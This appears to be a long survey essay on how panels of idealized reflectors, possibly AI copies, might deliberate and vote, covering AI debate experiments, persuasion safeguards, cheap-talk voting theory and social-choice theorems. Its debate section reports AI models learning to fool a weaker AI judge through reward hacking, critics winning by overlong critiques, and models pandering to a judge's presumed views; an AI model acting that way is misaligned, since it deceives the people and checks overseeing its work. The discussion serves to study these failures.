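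*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied how 68 people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of them started with a false general belief about their topic.

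| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific topics, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. The judges on scientific topics started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it, so debate may have weakened their false beliefs more than it helped them learn the truth.

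The COVID-19 study also shows how much harm one persuasive speaker can do. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges showed no significant difference.

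AI judges gave more mixed results. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief, then had panels of judges discuss the debates. When all the judges were copies of one model, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, which is another reason to avoid filling a panel with copies of one person.

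In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer an explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairings of a stronger AI debater with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to take the objections on trust. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Reflectors of similar ability may therefore gain little from criticizing one another unless the critic has studied the argument much more closely than the judge.

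Critics can also win unfairly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to write mathematical solutions that would convince a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, which approved more solutions even as they got worse. Adding a critic trained to find flaws kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room for nuance, and requiring short claims on a panel has the same benefit and drawback.

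*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the only attempt covered here to train models in prover-estimator debate. It used very small models and questions about long texts. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Such small models are poor evidence of what capable reflectors would do, but the result suggests that a theorem about ideal play won't by itself make participants honest.

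### When there is no answer key

Debate ends with a claim that the judge can check. If Ines asks how many people the policy would kill, the last step may be a figure in a hospital record. If she asks whether the policy's benefits justify those deaths, the dispute may come down to final values, and then there is no lie to expose. Debate can still show exactly where the two sides differ, but declaring a winner would impose the judge's values on everyone else.

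Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. They first recorded which side each of four models favoured, then described a judge likely to disagree with it and asked it to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. They were more persuasive when defending their own views, which is encouraging for honesty, but another model rated their arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant.

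The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, no matter how the researchers varied the debaters. Carro and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably relying heavily on its prior beliefs. But one side might have had the better case, and without an answer key it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

A panel should probably hide the judge's current leanings from the debaters, so they have less opportunity to pander. It also seems better to let speakers use reasons they don't accept themselves, as long as they admit it. One of the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion rules out such reasons, but enforcing it would stop someone who cares only about total well-being from showing a colleague that a tax fails by the colleague's own egalitarian standards, even though that argument can be perfectly honest.

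Biased judges are a problem for debates about facts as well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists systematic human error as a major open problem for debate. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of claim, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards it. On a question of value, the panel might never discover that this had happened.

### Rules that protect the listener

Debate lets reflectors hear the other side, but it doesn't stop someone from flattering them or wearing them down. Designers could add further protections, but nobody has tried these on idealized reflectors, so the case for them comes mostly from reasoning about how people influence one another.

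Putting all exchanges in writing removes interruptions, tone of voice and much of the effect of personal charm. It also creates a record of what each person said, which others can challenge. But some people explain themselves badly on paper, and a witness's voice may convey how much something mattered better than a transcript can. Writing also leaves plenty of room for manipulation, since a false argument can be as fluent as a true one.

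A compulsory delay between hearing an argument and acting on it weakens panic and false urgency, and gives opponents time to reply. The wait matters little to reflectors with no deadline, but it can also weaken the effect of true arguments. A month after hearing the patient's story, Ines may again treat the deaths as a number, and she may have spent that month thinking of excuses for her original view.

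Some of the tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, such as nagging, sulking or threatening to end a friendship, work by making refusal unpleasant. A reflector with the right to withdraw can escape them by leaving, but she can also leave when a good argument makes her uncomfortable. One compromise would let her refuse to deal with a particular person but require her to consider their argument, restated by somebody else in neutral language.

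Open logs make it harder to tell different colleagues different things or to apply pressure in private. They can also help expose a manipulator who always picks whichever of ten ordinary remarks best serves their aim, because the pattern may show up across hundreds of messages even if no single one looks suspicious. But members who know that everyone will read their words may stop sharing half-formed ideas and may find it embarrassing to change their minds. A manipulator can also study the logs to learn what sways each listener. The panel could reduce both problems by keeping members' private judgements sealed and releasing exploratory notes only after a delay.

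If the reflectors are computer models, the panel can restore a copy of a reflector from before the conversation and ask whether she endorses how it changed her, which is impossible with ordinary people. Barnes and Christiano save copies of speakers to catch shifting meanings. Here, the copy would check what happened to a listener.

The result depends heavily on what the copy is shown. If the panel only tells the earlier Ines that she will come to oppose the policy, she may reject the change because she hasn't heard the reasons for it. If it replays the whole conversation, whatever misled her the first time may mislead her again. A better test would give several copies the same facts and arguments in different forms. Some would read the patient's story, others a plain summary, and others would hear the strongest reply first. If nearly all of them turned against the policy, the reasons probably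 changed their minds. If only those who read the story turned against it, the change depended on how the colleague presented the case.

It still wouldn't know that the change was a mistake. Some things may be impossible to appreciate from a summary, and the copies who read the vivid version may be the ones who understand what the disease is like. The test also favours the reflector's starting views, although the panel exists partly to correct them. If an ancient Greek came to reject glorious death in battle, his earlier self might be appalled. An objection from an earlier copy is therefore a good reason to reopen the discussion, but the copy shouldn't be able to reverse the change on its own.

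## How the decision rule and the speaking order affect honesty and influence

Debate rules help listeners test what they hear, but they can't make a reflector reveal something only he knows. Suppose he has studied a question for years and privately concluded that the case for a change is weak. Whether admitting this is in his interest depends on what the panel will do with the admission, and therefore on the rule it will use to decide after the debate.

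Economists analyse this with models of cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff and listeners can't check whether it is true. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) applies such a model to a committee that must either keep the status quo or change it. Each member has a private signal, a piece of evidence that usually points the right way, and a private bias, the amount of evidence they need before they support the change. The members all report their signals at once, lying whenever it helps them, and then vote.

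### A jury of three

The paper's example is a jury. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of the three jurors has seen one clue that the others haven't. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three clues point to guilt, while severe jurors want to convict if at least one does.

Suppose Ada is severe, Ben and Carl are cautious, and all three know this. A conviction needs all three votes. Before voting, they hold a straw poll, a non-binding vote in which each reports a clue. Ada's clue points to innocence.

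If Ben or Carl has also seen a clue pointing to innocence, he will report it, and both of them will vote to acquit whatever Ada says. Her report changes the verdict only if both of their clues point to guilt. In that case, two of the three clues point to guilt, which is enough for Ada to favor conviction but not enough for Ben and Carl. If she falsely reports a clue pointing to guilt, they will convict. She can lie without knowing what they have seen, because the lie makes no difference in any other case. A strategic speaker therefore considers only the cases in which her words would change the result.

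Ben and Carl can work this out too, so they will stop trusting Ada when she reports a clue pointing to guilt. The jury will then lose her evidence even when she is telling the truth.

Switching to majority rule doesn't help this jury, because Ben and Carl are the majority and Ada still has to persuade both of them. Peter Coughlan proved in 2000 that when members know one another's biases and those biases differ, no voting rule makes everyone willing to share everything they know.

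Majority rule does help if the jurors don't know one another's biases. Ada's report can change the verdict in two situations. In one, the other two jurors are cautious and have each seen a clue pointing to guilt, so a lie gets her the conviction she wants. In the other, they are severe and have each seen a clue pointing to innocence. A lie would lead them to convict, but even Ada wants an acquittal because all three clues point to innocence.

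Let p be the probability that a clue is right, and q the probability that any other juror is cautious. Given what Ada has seen, the chance that a lie would help her is q² × p(1 − p), and the chance that it would backfire is (1 − q)² × (p³ + (1 − p)³). If clues are right 70% of the time and half of all jurors are cautious, these chances are 5.25% and 9.25%, so Ada tells the truth. A lie is more likely to backfire in this case because clues tend to agree, so the other jurors have probably seen something similar to what she has.

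A cautious juror who has seen a clue pointing to guilt faces the mirror image of this choice. The whole jury is honest only if q is moderate, and how moderate depends on the quality of the evidence:

| How often a clue is right | Everyone is honest if the chance that another juror is cautious is between |
|---|---|
| 60% | 48% and 52% |
| 70% | 43% and 57% |
| 90% | 26% and 74% |

With weak evidence, which may be all that reflectors have on a moral question, the range is very narrow.

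Under unanimity, Ada can lie safely. If she then learns that the others reported innocence, she can vote to acquit, and her vote alone blocks the conviction. Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved more generally that, under unanimity, members can all share their signals honestly only if they are certain never to disagree about which evidence would justify the change. In that case, they can also share honestly under every other threshold rule.

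The theorem assumes that everyone agrees which way each piece of evidence points, and people often don't. Dropping that assumption would probably make honest sharing harder still. But the theorem doesn't apply to evidence that listeners can check. A reflector who has found a hospital record can show it to the others, although she could keep quiet about it. The problem is worst for things the others can't check, such as how confident she feels or how convincing she found an argument after a year of thought. Members who value honesty for its own sake would also lie less than the theorem predicts.

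Requiring unanimity may still protect a minority from a terrible outcome. But a reflector who wants change can then exaggerate the case for it, knowing she can always block the change later. Discussing under one rule and deciding under another wouldn't remove this incentive, because members would speak with the final vote in mind.

### When talking makes a decision worse

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002), in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, studied committees of three whose members care partly about the common good and partly about a private interest. Some members have no evidence, and they are the most tempted to mislead because they can pretend to have evidence for whichever option they prefer.

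Under majority rule, everyone can be honest if private interests matter little enough and the chance that a member has evidence is neither too high nor too low. If hardly anyone has evidence, an uninformed member expects the others to vote for their private interests unless she invents some. If nearly everyone has it, her report is most likely to matter when the other two members have conflicting evidence, and a false report can then tip the result her way. Under unanimity, full honesty is never possible in this model.

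Discussion can lead a committee that needs unanimity to a worse decision than it would reach without discussion. In one of the paper's examples, private interests make up a tenth of what members care about, each member has about a 31% chance of having evidence, and the evidence is right 68% of the time. One of the three members has evidence for the change. The other two have none and lean slightly against it, but would support it if they knew everything the committee knows.

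Without discussion, all three vote for the change. Each uninformed member reasons that her vote matters only if both of the others vote yes, and that they may have good evidence for doing so. With discussion, members who want the change argue for it whatever they know, so listeners can't tell whether a speaker has evidence. The two uninformed members hear one speech in favour, learn that nobody else has anything to add, and block a change that all three should have supported. Under majority rule, the kinds of discussion the paper considers never cause this sort of mistake.

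### Whether the voting rule matters when talk is free

These results depend on restricting how people communicate. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allowed any number of rounds, public or private messages and, at first, an impartial mediator. They proved that every voting rule except unanimity then makes the same set of outcomes possible. Unanimity allows only some of those outcomes.

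If the members settle on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it, one person voting differently changes nothing under any rule short of unanimity, so nobody has a reason to deviate. Members can gain by acting strategically only in the discussion, where the gain from lying depends on how the group turns reports into a decision. The group can use the same method whether the formal rule requires five or seven votes out of nine. Under unanimity, a single member can overturn the agreed decision by voting differently, so some agreements don't hold. The result extends to more than two options and to any rule under which no single voter can block an outcome that the others support.

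The theorem is about which outcomes are possible and doesn't predict which one a group will reach. It also allows people to vote for something they dislike because their vote makes no difference. Austen-Smith and Feddersen objected to this with an example of seven voters, four who prefer a change and three who prefer the status quo, whose preferences no evidence can alter. If everyone votes as though their vote might matter, the change wins when it needs four votes and loses when it needs five.

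Gerardi and Yariv showed that their result still holds when voters can't cast votes that could never help them, provided that evidence could change everyone's mind. Reflectors meet this condition while they are still open to persuasion, but the five members of camp A don't, because they prefer P whatever they learn. The choice between a simple majority and a larger one may therefore matter little while a panel is working out the facts, but a great deal once its members disagree only about final values.

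Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and varied how much members' interests conflicted. Without discussion, results differed significantly between the rules, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and made decisions better for the group under every rule. Participants usually revealed their private information, and their messages predicted the group's choice well.

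People in the laboratory therefore seem more honest than the unanimity theorem suggests, though not perfectly honest. Gerardi and Yariv describe an earlier experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey in which people in straw polls also tended to reveal what they knew, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicted. Students playing for small sums may have less reason to lie than reflectors deciding what a powerful AI should do.

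*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, identifies an advantage of unanimity that these models leave out. It models a committee that can keep gathering evidence until enough members vote to stop. In this model, rules closer to unanimity led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while simple majority rule was more vulnerable to impatient members. A panel could therefore require near-unanimity to end the discussion and a smaller majority to make the decision. Members who expected to lose might then stall, so the panel would need to limit how long they could stall.

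### Banning straw polls

A straw poll gives people like Ada a chance to mislead others. *Should straw polls be banned?* (Ali and Bohren, 2019) examines whether forbidding one helps a dean who appoints a committee of experts to decide whether to hire someone. The experts all want the same thing, but they are more willing to hire than the dean is. The dean chooses the size of the committee and how many votes a hire needs. If the members adopt the pattern of voting that suits them best, the dean gains nothing by stopping them from talking.

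This is because the experts can get around the rule without sharing any evidence. Suppose the dean appoints seven people and requires five yes votes. Two of them could always vote yes, leaving the other five to vote on their evidence. The committee would then act like a group of five that needs three yes votes. The dean does best to choose a size and a threshold at which the experts would all vote on their evidence anyway, and a straw poll then doesn't change the outcome.

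The paper judges the ban only by the dean's interests. On a panel, the dean's counterpart is whoever appoints the reflectors, and they presumably set up the panel because they trusted its conclusions more than their own. Reflectors also disagree with one another, unlike the experts in the model. The result therefore gives designers who mistrust their panel a reason not to bother with a ban, but it is little evidence about whether straw polls are good for the members.

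A ban can also help the dean, for example when the committee's size is already fixed or when members can't coordinate on playing different roles. A panel fixed at nine members might be such a case.

### Who gets heard

So far, everyone has had an equal chance to speak, but even honest members may have little influence. *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation* (Myers 2012) argues that whether someone can share information depends on whether their interests place them in the majority or the minority. If the only member of camp C warns that option P has a hidden flaw, the five members of camp A may assume that she is just trying to stop P and ignore her, even if she is right.

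The decision rule also affects who speaks. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) compared five-person groups with different numbers of women, some deciding by majority and others by unanimity. Overall, women spoke less than men and had less authority. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to be unanimous and when groups with many women decided by majority.

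One explanation is that majority rule lets the majority win without listening to the minority, while unanimity requires every member's agreement. When women are the majority, unanimity gives the extra bargaining power to the men. On a panel, unanimity helps the lone member of camp C be heard, but the result about honesty implies that it also makes it safer for her to exaggerate.

Domination is not inevitable, however. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which ordinary citizens discuss policy. Groups did not routinely or strongly move towards the nearer extreme or towards the views of socially advantaged members. If anything, they became slightly more moderate and moved slightly away from the advantaged members' views.

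Deliberative Polls give participants balanced briefing materials and trained moderators. Participants record their final opinions privately, and the groups don't have to reach a decision. The results therefore show what well-run discussion can achieve, but members of a panel that has to decide something have more reason to push for the outcome they want.

### What happens when models speak in turn

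Speaking order can matter even when nobody has higher status. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked three language models to judge who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because human commenters had disagreed about them. In the simultaneous format, the models answered separately, read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the round-robin format, they answered in turn, so later speakers saw the earlier verdicts before giving their own.

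In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. But in the round-robin format, GPT-4.1 followed the model that answered first. When Claude went first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered separately. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed only about 40% of the time, so Claude seems to have disagreed more often after seeing GPT-4.1's verdict than without seeing it.

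Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical analysis of all the discussions. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of a model choosing a particular verdict.

| Model | It gave this verdict in the previous round | Another model has just given this verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.5 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

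GPT-4.1 therefore tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but to adopt the other models' verdicts if it had not yet given its own. With all three models in the round-robin format, nearly every discussion ended in agreement. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the disputes ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 tended to favour, that the person telling the story was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

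The disputes have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show which format produced better judgements, but it does show that the speaking order can produce agreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and newer models may behave differently. When they told the models in another test to give more weight to reaching agreement, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini, but the share of disputes that ended in agreement rose much less. Sometimes two models answering simultaneously swapped positions and so still disagreed.

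In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied imitation in a simulated village. It had seven ordinary agents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a much stronger elder who shared food and formed alliances. Each day, the agents acted, read a summary of what everyone had done and updated their values. The researchers scored those values from −4 (entirely selfish) to +4 (entirely cooperative).

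Over 30 days, the average score of agents that started out selfish rose from −0.16 to 0.88. When the researchers made the elder's cooperation fail, the scores of similar agents barely changed, from −0.65 to −0.60. When the elder succeeded but the agents learned they could never match his abilities, their scores rose about half as much as in the original experiment. The selfish agents therefore seem to have copied what worked for somebody like them, rather than accepting a moral reason for sharing. Agents that started with cooperative values improved even when the elder failed.

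In another version, the researchers picked an ordinary agent and told the others that a prophecy had named it the "Chosen One". Chosen agents that were already inclined to cooperate saw their reputations rise steadily, although they had received no special abilities. The village had no debates or votes, and the researchers had told the agents to regard the elder as important, so this is only indirect evidence about panels. Still, it suggests that designers should be wary of naming a chair or lead expert, since the title may attract followers before its holder has made any arguments.

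### Turn order, anonymity, moderation and secret ballots

The round-robin results favour having reflectors submit their first judgements at the same time. After that, taking turns is useful because it lets them answer one another, but the panel should randomise the order. If the reflectors are computer models, the panel can also repeat the discussion with a different first speaker and see whether the conclusion changes. One drawback of simultaneous answers is that reflectors may stick to their first verdicts, as GPT-4.1 almost always did. A panel could ask members for probabilities instead of verdicts, so that they can shift a little without publicly reversing themselves.

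Anonymity could mean hiding who wrote an argument or hiding what each member wants. Hiding names makes it harder for a revered member to win by reputation, though colleagues who have talked for years will probably recognize one another's style. Hiding what members want has subtler effects. *A Note on Preference Uncertainty and Communication in Committees* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2008) examines them in a model with an adviser and a decision-maker who each have their own signal. If neither knows the other's bias, the adviser is honest as long as the chance that they share a bias is at least 1 − p, where p is now the probability that their signals agree.

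Suppose the adviser's and decision-maker's signals agree 80% of the time and the two have a 30% chance of sharing a bias. If their biases are hidden, the adviser tells the truth, and the decision-maker always makes the choice she would make with all the evidence. If both biases are public, she does so only 93% of the time, because she can no longer believe an adviser with the opposite bias. The adviser does better when biases are public, getting the outcome he would want with all the evidence 93% of the time, compared with 86% when they are hidden.

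If the chance of sharing a bias is only 10%, secrecy no longer produces honesty, and both sides would do better if their biases were known. But they can't credibly reveal them just by talking, since that works only if the chance is at least 50%. A panel's designers might be able to reveal them instead, because they recorded each reflector's starting state and could publish what it shows about the reflector's values.

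This gives the panel another reason to share evidence first. Early on, members don't know who will end up on the winning side, so honesty is more likely to benefit them. After years of discussion, they will know one another's values well and may no longer trust reports from the other camps. If everyone had to declare their values at the outset, they would reach that point sooner.

The Deliberative Polls offer some support for using moderators, but they also used balanced materials and private questionnaires, so the effect of moderation alone is unclear. A moderator who guarantees each member some speaking time would help people like the lone member of camp C, particularly under majority rule. But a moderator who decides which arguments deserve more time could easily dominate the panel, so it seems safer to set time limits in advance and let members trade or give away their turns.

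Secret ballots make threats and bribes less effective, because nobody can check whether a member voted as promised. But members may vote carelessly if they never have to defend their choice, and secrecy doesn't stop them from misreporting their preferences on the ballot. The panel could require written reasons while keeping the votes sealed. If a single vote can block a decision, the panel could also let the objector explain why anonymously, so that the others can respond to the argument without knowing whom to pressure.

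## Deciding by vote

A panel can share all its evidence, argue well and still end up divided. The nine reflectors in the running example differ only in their final values, and they have to choose among P, Q, R and the compromise M. The obvious method is to vote.

P wins under majority rule. It beats M by 5 votes to 4, Q by 5 to 3 with camp C indifferent, and R by 5 to 1 with camp B indifferent. Camp A gets everything it wants and the other four members get nothing, although A would have given up only 30 of its 100 points by accepting M.

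Suppose the members instead score every option from 0 to 100, and the highest total wins. If everyone is honest, M gets 620 points and P gets 500. But if all five members of camp A score M at 0, M drops to 270 and P wins. The other camps can't save M by exaggerating in return, because four scores of 100 add up to only 400. If everyone else is honest, two liars in A are enough to make P win, since they bring M down to 480, while one would only bring it down to 550. Scoring therefore protects this minority only if most of the majority is honest.

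Adding up the scores also treats a point as worth the same to everyone, although the camps' scales can't be compared. If A's members had more than 1.8 times as much at stake as the others, P would have the higher total even with honest scores.

A third method is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and choose whatever it ranks first. This is also known as proportional chances voting. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if the panel draws it, and its owner then gets whatever she put first. But the result is poor. M has no chance of winning, although every camp would prefer it to the draw:

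| Rule | Result | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | P | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Scoring, everyone honest | M | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Scoring, A scores M at 0 | P | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One ballot drawn at random | P, Q or R, with chances of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 11.1 |

### Cycles and agenda control

Majority rule at least gives this panel a clear answer, because P beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in the 18th century that there may not be one.

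A different panel of nine might split into three camps of three over options X, Y and Z. The first camp ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. In pairwise votes, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by 6 to 3. Whichever option the panel picks, six members prefer the same alternative.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) note in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that cycles like this give power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. The third option always wins, so a chair who wants X can start with Y against Z. Y wins, then loses to X. Starting with Z against X leads to Y, and starting with X against Y leads to Z.

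Voters who foresee this can change their votes, but the chair keeps the same power over the outcome by choosing a different order. If the panel starts with Y against Z, the second camp knows that Y would then lose to X, the camp's least favourite. It therefore votes for Z, which wins the first round and then beats X. The chair can no longer get X by bringing it in last, but can get it by bringing in Y last.

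It is unclear how often cycles would arise on a real panel. If every ranking were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of members and options grew. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with random preferences, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options quickly approaches 100% as the number of options grows. But real preferences aren't random, and a cycle among unpopular options does no harm. In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) cites strong evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner.

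That is only moderately reassuring, because elections usually have a few candidates, while a panel deciding what an AI should do might have countless options. Cycles are also unavoidable when selfish camps divide something up. If three equal camps each have a third of the resources, two can vote to split everything 50–50. The camp left with nothing can then offer one of the others 60% and keep 40%. Any division can lose this way, because two camps can always gain by taking the third's share.

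### Arrow's theorem

A better rule might seem able to avoid such problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do so while meeting a short list of apparently reasonable conditions. The theorem applies to any finite group of at least two members ranking at least three options:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a collective ranking that compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
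- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that any rule meeting all of these conditions has a dictator, a member whose strict preferences always become the group's. The Unanimity Rule that Adler derived for idealized advisers avoids this result by leaving some options incomparable, and majority rule avoids it by allowing cycles. Scoring from 0 to 100 falls outside the theorem because it uses more information than rankings contain.

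One proof of the theorem uses Condorcet's cycle. A group is decisive if the collective ranking always follows its members when they agree. By the third condition, the whole panel is decisive. Split any decisive group in two, and suppose that the first part ranks the options X, Y, Z, the second part Y, Z, X, and everyone outside the group Z, X, Y. Both parts prefer Y to Z, so the collective ranking must put Y above Z. If it also puts X above Z, the first part prevails against everyone else. If it doesn't, then Y must be above X, and the second part prevails against everyone else. A further step shows that a group that can prevail alone on one pair is decisive on every pair. So every decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller one, and repeating the argument leads to a single decisive person.

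### Why almost every voting rule sometimes rewards lying

A panel might not need a full collective ranking, since it only has to choose one option, but its members may still gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one member is a dictator, who always gets her favourite of the possible winners, or a member can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

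The theorem can be derived from Arrow's. The derivation starts with a rule under which nobody can gain by lying. To compare X and Y, we move both to the top of every ballot, without changing which of them each member prefers, and see which wins. If a member could change that winner by reordering the options lower on her ballot, she would sometimes gain by doing so dishonestly. The result must therefore depend only on how the members rank X and Y. Comparing every pair this way produces a collective ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so the rule must have a dictator.

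Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that Gibbard's version also covers ballots on which members grade the options, so it applies to scoring from 0 to 100. The theorem implies only that members can gain by lying in some situations. On the panel of nine, no single member can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But once one member of A has scored M at 0, another can change the result by doing the same.

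A rule that allows only two possible winners can avoid the problem. If the panel had to choose between P and M by majority vote, every member would have reason to vote honestly. But someone would first have to pick the two options, which brings back the problem of agenda control.

### What chance can achieve

Drawing a ballot at random gives members no reason to lie, and it doesn't give any one person all the power. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether more attractive rules could do the same. He considered rules that turn ranked ballots without ties into a probability for each option. He called a rule strategyproof only if no member can raise her expected utility by lying, whatever utilities underlie her ranking.

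Gibbard proved that every such rule amounts to a lottery over two types of simpler rule: those where a single member's ballot determines the result, and those where only two fixed options can win. The proof considers a member who swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can only move probability between those two options. The amount it moves splits into a part that depends only on her own ballot and a part that depends only on how everybody ranks the two options. The first part corresponds to the single-ballot rules and the second to the two-option rules.

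One rule of this kind draws two options at random and lets the majority choose between them. On the panel of nine, P would win with probability 1/2, M with 1/3 and Q with 1/6. This lottery is worth 73.3 to A, 40 to B and 20 to C, so every camp would prefer it to drawing a ballot. But if someone added two catastrophes to the list, the panel would have a 1 in 15 chance of drawing both and having to pick one.

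A voting rule is strategyproof if no member can gain by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with the proof that, when there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never picks an option everybody ranks below another must choose a member at random, with fixed probabilities, and follow her ballot. If the rule also treats all members equally, each must have the same chance of being chosen.

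Gibbard also showed that this can't guarantee a good result. If the panel must never choose a lottery when another would be better for every member, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed member decide everything. The proof relies on a compromise like M. When members have different favourites, each with some chance of winning, a compromise can be worth more to every member than the chance of getting her own favourite, but it can't win because nobody ranks it first.

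These results assume that nobody is indifferent between options, which isn't true of the panel. Drawing a ballot still works for the panel because each member has a single favourite. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of the random ballot to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even by a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

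### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery uses chance differently, to deal with cycles directly. It gives each option a probability such that, for any rival option, the expected number of members who prefer the lottery's result is at least as high as the expected number who prefer the rival. With three equal camps in a cycle, each option gets a probability of one third, for the same reason that a good player of rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time. It follows from John von Neumann's work on such games that a maximal lottery always exists.

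Brandt gives an example with unequal camps. Two voters rank the options X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three, and Z beats X by one. The maximal lottery chooses X with 60% probability, and Y and Z with 20% each. Against Y, for instance, it has a 60% chance of winning by one vote and a 20% chance of losing by three, so its expected margin is zero. There is no agenda to control, because the probabilities depend on all the head-to-head votes at once.

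Maximal lotteries also prevent clones, which are options so similar that every member ranks them next to each other, from changing the other options' chances. Suppose the panel with three equal camps chose at random among all the options in the cycle. Supporters of Z could split it into two slightly different versions and raise its total chance from a third to a half. Under a maximal lottery, X and Y would each keep a third, and the remaining third would go to whichever version of Z the majority preferred.

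Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that under mild technical conditions this is the only rule that handles clones in this way and is consistent across groups. Consistency here means that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group can choose it too. That would be useful for a panel that deliberates in separate groups. With an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings, the maximal lottery is unique.

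But it isn't strategyproof. In Brandt's example, if one of the voters who rank the options Y, Z, X pretends to prefer Z to Y, Y's lead over Z shrinks to one vote. All three majorities are then equally narrow, so each option gets a one-third chance. By ranking her favourite lower, she has raised its chance from 20% to 33% and cut her least favourite's from 60% to 33%. Without ties, the rule offers only a very weak guarantee. A member can't lie in a way that makes every possible outcome at least as good for her as every outcome possible under honesty, with at least one improvement.

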